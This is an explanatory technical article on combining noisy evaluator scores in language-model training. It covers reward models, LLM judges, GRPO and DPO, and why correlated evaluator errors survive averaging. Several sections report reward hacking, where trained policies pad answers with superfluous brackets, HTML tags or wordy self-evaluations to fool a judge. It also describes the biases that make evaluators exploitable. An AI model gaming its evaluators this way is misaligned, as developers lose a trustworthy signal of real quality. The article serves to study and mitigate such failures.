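# Learning one preference signal from several imperfect evaluators: how combining noisy scores shapes language-model training

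## How evaluator scores train a language model, and how a single score gets exploited

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. During post-training, developers change what it tends to write, so that it follows instructions and gets its arithmetic right. Much of post-training relies on scores. The model writes several responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. People can do the scoring, but a training run needs more scores than anyone can afford to buy, so most come from evaluators, a term that covers any automatic source of scores for a model's responses.

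The target quality is what designers want from a response, such as correctness, helpfulness, or faithful translation. Evaluators measure it imperfectly, and training raises the score even when the score reflects something else. The model being trained is called the policy because it is mathematically a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers who distrust any single evaluator can use several and combine their outputs with an aggregation rule, a function that returns one reward or one preference label. Whether combining evaluators helps depends on how training uses scores to change the policy and how that process can fail.

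### Four kinds of evaluator

A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a public benchmark of reward models at the time. Each test used a school mathematics problem with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (around 170 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (around 480 words). An unbiased model would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often at either length, but none of the five did. An older model favoured the padded answers, though it did no better than chance when the answers were of ordinary length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference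 for length, and seem to have overcorrected. All five models also penalised hedging, and putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer cut their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

A language-model judge is an ordinary language model with grading instructions. It can give one response a mark, say from 1 to 5, or compare two responses and name the better. Its verdict may shift with irrelevant details such as the order of the answers, a fake citation, or a claim that 90% of people prefer answer B. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested for nine such biases and found that the judges of 2026 hardly change their verdicts when the two answers swap places, which was an old complaint about such judges. They also tested typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing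 any text, and these fared worse. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical one's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Biases also differ from judge to judge. Most of the models in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.

Rubric checks score a response against a list of criteria specific to its prompt (for a medical question, perhaps "says when to see a doctor"). A judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the total. The judge's biases still affect the reward, and the policy can also learn to exploit the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts an earlier observation that models padded their responses with wordy self-evaluations that fooled the checker, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found policies that scored well with their training judge without writing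 better responses.

Text metrics are the oldest of the four. BLEU and ROUGE count how many words and phrases a response shares with a reference text, while later metrics such as CometKiwi are small trained models that rate translations. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) recalls that when researchers used the overlap metrics as training rewards, models produced the right words but their text was no longer fluent. He argues more broadly that metrics and reward models do the same job, and that researchers in the two fields rarely read each other's work. As a test, he ran the 2022 version of CometKiwi, with 550 million parameters, on a reward-model benchmark of hard translation pairs. The results show that an evaluator can do well on one task and poorly on a closely related one. CometKiwi scored 86 from English into Chinese, against 80 for the far larger GPT-4o,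 but only 59 from Chinese into English, against GPT-4o's 77.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt with a label that says which is better. To turn such labels into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that the difference between scores sets the odds of winning:

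P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. With equal scores, each response wins half the time; a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Because only the difference between scores matters, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 3 from one reward model is not necessarily comparable to a score of 3 from another.

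Training fits the scores by making the observed labels as probable as possible. For a pair in which c is the chosen response and d the rejected one, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(c) − r(d))

If the reward model already scores the chosen response higher by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen response lower by 2, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction is stronger. The formula has no term for quality, so the reward model learns to reward whatever separates chosen from rejected responses in its data. If the chosen responses tend to be longer or more confident, it learns to reward length and confidence too.

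### Three routes from the score to the policy

The simplest way to use a score leaves the model unchanged. In best-of-K selection, the model draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A developer can also fine-tune the model on these winners, which Lambert calls rejection sampling. Even without fine-tuning, selection shifts the distribution of responses away from the original. This shift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For best-of-K, it is approximately log K − (K − 1)/K, which is about 1.8 for 16 draws and only about 5.9 for 1,000. Moving further from the original model by selection alone therefore takes many more samples.

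Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π_ref the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

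where Z(x) merely makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential deserves attention. If an evaluator overrates some response by an amount e, the ideal policy inflates that response's odds against a correctly rated one by a factor of exp(e/β). With β at 0.1, an error of half a point makes a factor of about 148. Optimization does not pass an evaluator's errors on in proportion. It magnifies them.

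In practice developers approach this solution by many small updates, and a common method for them is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, 64 in that work, and an evaluator scores them all. Each response then gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the others. Take four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0: their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Rewards of 0.52, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.50 give exactly the same advantages. When the responses in a group are about equally good, the division blows up whatever small differences remain, and those may be nothing but evaluator error.

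Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term in Z(x). Since Bradley–Terry uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, the Z terms cancel, and what remains is a loss on the policy's own probabilities:

L = −log σ( β log[π(c|x)/π_ref(c|x)] − β log[π(d|x)/π_ref(d|x)] )

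The DPO loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to the starting model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Before training, evaluators label one response in each pair as chosen. Basic DPO gives every pair equal weight, so a label that is narrowly wrong counts as much as one that is clearly right.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the training reward by exploiting evaluator errors, without improving target quality. A compact way to write it comes from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats a judge's score as a sum:

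score = true reward + bias + noise

Reward hacking is happening when the average of the bias term rises during training. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model scores well on its training examples but poorly on new ones, by the same measure. A policy that hacks its reward also scores well on new prompts, but the evaluator's measure was somewhat inaccurate from the start.

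Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of how a single score gets exploited, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of data points they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to score the results. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, under both best-of-K selection and reinforcement learning.

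The gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-K and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and the constants α and β depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the penalty strength above). The best-of-K curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K formula using runs with up to 1,000 draws, then found that it still held at 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

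Their explanation of the decline matters for anyone who hopes to average errors away. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Picking responses with a high proxy score then yields an expected gold score of

proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is luck and the other half is real, so the gold score never falls. Because it did fall in the experiments, the proxies must have had other kinds of errors, either noise with a different distribution or flaws that selection exploits.

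The gold reward model in this experiment is itself a model, and its labels were perfectly consistent, unlike people's. Still, the pattern has held up in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods also over-optimize, although they train no separate reward model. The curve found for reinforcement learning fits them too, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how a proxy's training data limits how far it can usefully be optimized. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, provided the policy had enough KL budget to use them. Under that formula, going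 from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by about 41%. For their smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact relationship is uncertain, but under either formula, labelling more pairs for the same evaluator raises the maximum gain slowly.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was a score from 1 to 5 from a language-model judge with 1.5 billion parameters, which was given the problem, the policy's reasoning and response, and the correct answer. Without any penalty in training, the judge's score rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to add superfluous brackets and new HTML tags, which the judge rewarded.

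| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% |
| Judge as reward, no penalty | 1.9% |
| Judge as reward, KL penalty | 55.5% |
| Judge as reward, gradient regularization | 67.8% |
| Rule-based reward, no penalty | 72.9% |

Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where they argue evaluators are least reliable. The policy was as large as its judge, and the figures for this size come from single runs. The damage was milder with a policy of 0.5 billion parameters, whose accuracy ended at 20.7%, up from 3.0% before training but far short of the 52.1% achieved with a rule-based reward. The KL penalty's success here need not contradict Gao and colleagues, because stopping early helps a great deal when the alternative is 1.9% accuracy.

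### What a second evaluator could add

Ackermann and colleagues could see the collapse because they also had a rule that compared the final answer with the answer key. This rule was a held-out evaluator, meaning it checked the results but played no part in training, and adding brackets could not raise its score. The example also shows why combining evaluators can help. A response that wrongly gets a high score from one evaluator may not get one from the others, so a policy that must score well on several at once has fewer errors to exploit.

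The biases described above partly support this. Adding evaluators reduces only the errors that they do not share. An older reward model that overrates long answers and a newer one that underrates them will partly offset each other. But all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave hedged answers lower scores, so their average would too.

The effect of combining scores also depends on whether the evaluators measure the same thing. Three reward models trained to predict the same people's preferences are noisy measurements of one quality. Each score can be written as s_j = q + e_j, with the same q in all of them, so every disagreement between them is error. Averaging makes sense here because it keeps q and the errors may cancel. The rule-based reward in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments instead adds a term for a correct answer to a term for the required format, so each score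 measures a different quality, s_j = q_j + e_j. If a response is correct but badly formatted, the two scores disagree without either being wrong. Their average is a trade-off between the two qualities, not a better estimate of either. The designers set that trade-off when they chose the weights, deliberately or not.

Differences between evaluators' scores often combine error with real differences in what the evaluators measure. In one of their test formats, Lukassen and colleagues asked the judge a separate question about each of six criteria, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and averaged the six probabilities. The criteria are different qualities, but one model gives all the answers, so they may share its biases. Conversely, two reward models may both be labeled "helpfulness" even though the people behind their training data meant different things by it. Their disagreement is then part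 error and part real difference, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much is due to each.

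## Which evaluator errors cancel when scores are combined

How much averaging helps depends on how much of their error the evaluators share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise by splitting each score into three parts:

s_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y)

The target quality of response y to prompt x is q. Evaluator j adds the same offset, b_j, to the score of every response to that prompt, plus an error, e_j, that varies with the response. The offset includes any average tendency to overrate or underrate responses to the prompt, so e_j averages zero over the responses that the policy would write. This split assumes that all the evaluators already score on the same scale.

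### Prompt offsets

An evaluator that scores poems generously and answers to tax questions harshly has large per-prompt offsets, but these do no harm when training compares responses to the same prompt, as best-of-K selection and DPO do. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the offset exactly. Offsets matter when a developer compares scores across prompts, such as by discarding every response that scores below some threshold.

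They can also make an evaluator look better than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept, but the correlation within a prompt was only 0.27. Most of the variation was between prompts (74% for GPT-5's scores and 81% for the reference scores), and agreement about those differences doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

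Part of the problem was that the judge used only about 20 distinct marks, so two-thirds of the pairs tied. When Landesberg instead asked the same judge which of two responses was better, its choices captured 61% of the possible improvement, against 21% for separate marks on the same pairs, though some of those pairs were very easy. In either format, training can use only the evaluator's information about differences between responses to one prompt, and e_j is what can mislead it.

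### How much averaging removes

Suppose that each of J evaluators has response errors with variance σ², and that the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error ē is the sum of all J² covariances, divided by J². Of these, J are an evaluator's covariance with itself, which is σ², and the other J(J − 1) average ρσ². So

Var(ē) = (1/J²) [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

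With independent errors the variance is σ²/J, and it goes to zero as evaluators are added. With ρ = 1 it stays at σ² however many there are. For anything in between, it falls towards ρσ² and gets no lower. A convenient way to express this is the effective number of evaluators, the number of independent ones whose average would be equally reliable:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Averaging the scores of four equally noisy evaluators whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 reduces noise as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones, and adding more such evaluators can't reduce it further than 1/ρ = 2 independent ones would. The formula for this effective number of evaluators, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), comes from survey sampling, where a pollster learns less from ten people on one street than from ten people across the country.

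The reason for the floor is easiest to see if each error has a shared part and an individual part, e_j = c + u_j, all independent of each other. Then

Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

and ρ is simply the share of the error variance that comes from c. Averaging works on u and leaves c alone. Errors can also be negatively correlated, and then averaging does better than it would with independent errors. The opposite length biases of older and newer reward models are an example.

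However, a low correlation between errors does not guarantee a better average. The formula assumes that every evaluator has the same error variance, but in practice a very noisy evaluator can be uncorrelated with the others and still make the average worse. The formula also assumes that all the scores measure the same quality, q. If one score measures correctness and another brevity, their "errors" relative to either quality may hardly correlate, and the formula would give a misleadingly high effective number for an average that measures neither.

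### Nine judges worth about two

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters choose between two options independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters join and approaches certainty. If nine independent voters are each right 68% of the time, their majority is right about 87% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the infallibility of huge groups follows only from unjustified premises, but they defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. With automatic evaluators, the main concern is independence, because they all read the same response and a misleading one may well mislead them all.

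Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the judges on a real panel are. The nine judges came from seven model families (two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek). In the main test, they labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI data set, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a vote counted as an error if it differed from their most common label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives an effective number of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B.

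Kohli then estimated how accurate the same judges would have been if their errors had been independent. The simulation kept each judge's error rates, such as how often it mistook "neither" for "contradicts" at each of three levels of difficulty, but drew the nine votes independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. This is higher than the 87% above largely because there are three labels, so wrong votes can split between two of them. The real judges were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

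The result also held on three other tests. SNLI has the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the task is to choose the more plausible of two explanations. In RewardBench, it is to choose the better of two responses to a prompt, which is the closest of these tasks to what evaluators do in training.

| Test | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
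|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or sampling at a higher temperature hardly changed the effective number of votes on MNLI, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Panels of five judges averaged 1.96 effective votes, so the last four judges added 0.22. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy. Larger panels are evidently not always more reliable when their members differ in quality and make the same mistakes.

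More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did not help much. Kohli tried Dawid–Skene estimation, which infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, and weighting votes by each judge's measured accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one on any of the four tests. A weighting based on the correlations between errors closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

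A panel is still useful when a developer has no answer key to show which judge is best, because it at least avoids picking a bad one. Some of the "errors" on MNLI are also debatable, since 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong came from the third of the data on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't fully explain the low effective number. It was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, and RewardBench has definite answers. Newer models than the judges tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, might have a different effective number.

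### Why models err alike

Using judges from different companies did not prevent correlation in Kohli's panel. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93.

Two larger studies found the same convergence in multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rates were 42% and 13%. Models shared more errors if they came from the same developer, had the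 same base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors, so two good models from unrelated companies tend to make the same mistakes. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, though there is no publicly stated connection between them.

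Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a stricter measure of similarity. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so their measure counts only agreement beyond what the two accuracies imply:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The cause is still unclear. In a preliminary analysis, they found that harder questions explained little of the trend, that it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that using a different architecture (Mamba) might not be enough to make the mistakes diverse again.

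An evaluator's similarity to the policy matters, as well as its similarity to other evaluators. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge still gave higher marks to models that resembled it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Evaluators much like the policy would therefore reward the mistakes it is most inclined to make.

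### Why selection makes errors worse

Training favours responses whose scores are much too high by chance, even when evaluator errors average zero. The more responses the policy tries, the larger the largest of these errors will be, whereas in ordinary measurement more data averages such errors out.

Afrin and Shihab put a limit on this for best-of-K selection. Let z_k be the evaluators' average error on the k-th response. They assume that z_k is sub-Gaussian, which means that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, for every number λ,

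E[exp(λz_k)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2)

If the errors really are normal, v is just the variance of the average error from the formula above. The overstatement is the winner's average score minus its true quality, and its expected value is at most

b̄ + √(2v log K)

where b̄ is the average offset, which plays no part in the choice, and log is the natural logarithm. The proof is short. The winner's error cannot be larger than the largest of the K errors, and for any positive λ,

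E[max z_k] ≤ (1/λ) log Σ E[exp(λz_k)] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The argument does not require the K errors to be independent.

For 32 draws, with σ = 1 and no offset, the limit works out as follows.

| Evaluators | v | Effective number | Limit on expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 2.63 |
| Four, ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 2.08 |
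| Infinitely many, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.86 |
| Four, independent | 0.25 | 4 | 1.32 |

Four independent evaluators are better than any number of evaluators with ρ = 0.5. The same formula also shows how much extra search a panel can withstand. Since v = σ²/J_eff, the limit depends on log K divided by the effective number of evaluators, J_eff. A single evaluator reaches 2.63 at 32 draws. Four evaluators with ρ = 0.5 reach it at 32^1.6 = 256 draws, infinitely many with ρ = 0.5 reach it at 32² = 1,024, and four independent evaluators reach it at 32⁴, or about a million.

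These are upper limits, and the typical overstatement is smaller. The response with the highest score often doesn't have the largest error, because scores also depend on quality. When Afrin and Shihab simulated normal errors in 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of draws, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit. They also bound the loss in target quality, compared with the best of the K responses, by 2√(2v log K). The simulated losses stayed below 12% of that bound.

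The assumption about large errors is the weak point, because a correlation summarises how evaluators err overall, while search selects for the rare response that fools all of them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that two groups of models can have identical accuracies and identical pairwise correlations and still differ in how often every member fails at once. In a test of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems from the MATH-500 set. That is 5.2%, about two and a half times what their correlations predicted, though the exact figure is uncertain because it rests on so few problems. Chen studied models that answer questions, not evaluators that score answers, but a panel of evaluators with the same weakness would have more large shared errors than ρ suggests.

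The assumption is even less likely to hold in reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab extend their result to searches that react to earlier scores, provided that the errors still average zero and stay sub-Gaussian given the search's history. But a policy in training drifts towards responses that the evaluators overrate, so the errors no longer average zero. Gao and colleagues' gold scores, which peaked and then fell, already showed that real proxies have worse errors than normally distributed noise. The bound describes a mild form of reward hacking, in which selection gains less than it seems to, and does not rule out a collapse.

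### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

Developers often treat disagreement between evaluators as a warning sign. It is a sign of something, but not of the errors that survive averaging. Measure disagreement on a response as D, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. With errors of the form c + u_j, and offsets that are the same for every evaluator,

E[D] = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

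The shared part c does not affect disagreement, because it moves every score and the mean by the same amount. Disagreement therefore measures u, which averaging already reduces, but most of the danger comes from c. Suppose a response deserves a 5. Scores of 3, 5 and 7 disagree widely but average to the correct value, whereas scores of 6.9, 7 and 7.1 nearly agree but average 2 points too high. D also rises if the evaluators have different offsets for a prompt, even though those offsets don't affect which response wins.

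Disagreement among Kohli's judges did pick out hard cases. The majority was right on 63.1% of the MNLI items where at least one judge dissented, and on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine agreed. But the unanimous panel was still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. A developer who filters out the contested examples will keep these errors.

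No cleverer statistic can close the gap, because the scores do not contain the information. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple substitution. Take any quantity h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to a prompt, such as a bonus for sounding confident and a matching deduction for sounding unsure. Now add h to the target quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error:

q′ = q + h, e_j′ = e_j − h

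The evaluators would give the same scores whether confidence is worthless and they all overrate it, or confidence makes a response better and they are right to reward it, so no analysis of the scores alone can show which is true. Fein and colleagues could identify the reward models' penalty for hedging as a mistake only because they had an answer key.

The proof allows any h, so a method can get around it by assuming something about how errors behave. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) model judges' scores as arising from several hidden factors: quality and shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. For continuous scores, their method uses the inverse of the covariance matrix between judges to separate direct links between particular judges from factors that affect many judges. It then treats the strongest of these factors as quality. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced the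 error of the combined scores by up to 26.8% compared with other methods. However, it relies on quality being the strongest shared factor. If a bias were stronger, the method would mistake it for quality, and the mistake could not be detected from the scores alone. Where the assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples, which provides evidence from outside the panel.

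Disagreement might still be useful for choosing what to train on. In a small trial, Afrin and Shihab used DPO to train one copy of a model on the prompts where evaluators disagreed most and another on randomly chosen prompts. Over three repetitions, the first copy did better on a held-out evaluator by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the average difference is −0.023 to 0.069, so the trial doesn't show whether choosing prompts by disagreement helps.

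### Outside checks

To measure a shared error, then, someone has to compare the panel with an independent estimate of quality. A held-out evaluator is the usual choice, but it makes errors of its own. Suppose it reports q + η, where η is independent noise with variance τ². Subtracting its score from the panel's average (and removing the offset) leaves ē − η in place of ē, and the variance of that is

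Var(ē − η) = Var(ē) + τ²

Noise in the check looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel, because subtracting the same wrong number from every evaluator's score shifts all the scores equally. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, Afrin and Shihab got an estimate of 1.626 using a check whose noise had variance 1. A developer could not tell from that estimate alone whether the error came from the panel or the check.

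A second check solves the problem if its noise, η₂, is independent of the first check's noise, η₁, and of the panel's errors. Compare the panel with each check separately and take the covariance of the two differences:

Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē)

The noise in the two checks is independent, so the panel's error is the only error they share. In the simulation this gave 0.623, almost exactly the true value.

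Independent checks are hard to find, however. If both checks are language models that favor confident answers as much as the panel does, their errors contain the same c, which cancels in the subtraction, and the panel looks better than it is. If the checks share a bias that the panel lacks, the panel looks worse than it is. Afrin and Shihab recommend checks that work in different ways, such as a program that verifies the final answer and a held-out judge. Good checks are hardest to find for open-ended writing, where the case for automatic evaluators is strongest. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a response that scored high on one model tended to score low on the other.

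### An audit of 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab tested how much combining helps in practice on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Ackermann and colleagues also used. They took five reward models, three of them closely related, and formed all 31 possible panels, from single models to the full five. A small language model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each panel chose one of those 32. They counted the chosen answer as correct if it exactly matched the answer key.

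Larger panels did better. The panel of five chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single reward model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced overstatement by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139), on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. Combining evaluators made the winning scores much less inflated and the winning answers slightly better. Theory leads us to expect this, because the error in the winner's score can shrink without changing which answer wins.

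How the five scores were combined made almost no difference to the number of correct choices on the 120 test problems:

| Rule for choosing among 32 answers | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on error covariance | 13 |
| Perfect choice | 44 |

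The rules that finished ahead of the mean led by only one problem, which is well within the noise, so the results don't show that any rule is better than the mean. But the best single model overstated its winners by 0.104 more than the mean did, which is a clear difference.

The data cannot support much more than that. The experiment used one task and one weak generator, which answered correctly only 3% of the time. All the rules missed most of the correct answers available. Five small reward models, three from one family, are also a poor test of what a diverse panel could do. In a separate run, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four of these models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

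They also turned the two-check method into a guarantee that needs only bounded scores and suitably independent checks, without assuming that large errors are rare. The guarantee was valid but useless at this scale. With 80 problems set aside to estimate the variance, the uncertainty in the estimate was much larger than the estimate, and no guarantee was tighter than the limits of the scoring scale. They calculated that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs of responses.

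## Putting scores on one scale and adding them with weights

Averaging makes sense only when the scores share a scale, and real evaluators rarely do. A judge might mark from 1 to 10 and a text metric from 0 to 1, while a Bradley–Terry reward model has no fixed range at all. The simplest aggregation rule is still a weighted sum:

S(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + … + w_J s_J(x, y)

Designers pick the weights to reflect how much each evaluator should count, but an evaluator's actual influence also depends on how widely its scores vary.

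### Why the widest spread wins

Suppose three evaluators score two responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Evaluator 1 (0 to 1) | Evaluator 2 (0 to 100) | Evaluator 3 (1 to 10) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 60 | 7 | 67.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 75 | 6 | 81.6 |

With equal weights, B wins by 13.7, although two of the three evaluators prefer A and a majority vote would choose it. Evaluator 2 alone decides the outcome because its two scores differ by 15, while the other evaluators' differences add up to only 1.3.

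Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give a formula for this dominance. They use the correlation between one evaluator's scores and the total, which shows how far a high total reflects that evaluator. With equal weights,

Corr(s_j, S) = (σ_j² + X_j) / (σ_j σ_S)

where σ_j is the standard deviation of evaluator j's scores, σ_S is that of the total, and X_j is the sum of evaluator j's covariances with the others. If the evaluators are uncorrelated, X_j is zero and the formula reduces to σ_j/σ_S. With standard deviations of 0.1, 15 and 1, the three correlations are 0.007, 0.998 and 0.067. Training on this total is, for practical purposes, training on evaluator 2.

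Less extreme differences in scale cause the same problem. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and three rewards in which one reward accounts for 91% of the total's variance, even though the other two agree with each other almost perfectly.

### Standardising also sets weights

The usual remedy is to standardise: subtract the mean of each evaluator's scores and divide by their standard deviation. The means cancel when we compare two responses, so A's lead over B becomes

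Σ (s_j(A) − s_j(B)) / σ_j

With standard deviations of 0.1, 15 and 1, the sum is 3 − 1 + 1, and A wins by 3. With standard deviations of 0.3, 5 and 1, it is 1 − 3 + 1, and B wins by 1. The responses' original scores are the same in both cases, but the standard deviations differ because they depend on which responses the developer used to estimate them. Evaluator 1's scores might vary much more across responses from many different models than across responses from one policy.

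Standardising the scores still involves a choice of weights, because dividing evaluator j's scores by their standard deviation σ_j gives that evaluator a weight of 1/σ_j. A difference of one standard deviation then counts the same on every evaluator.

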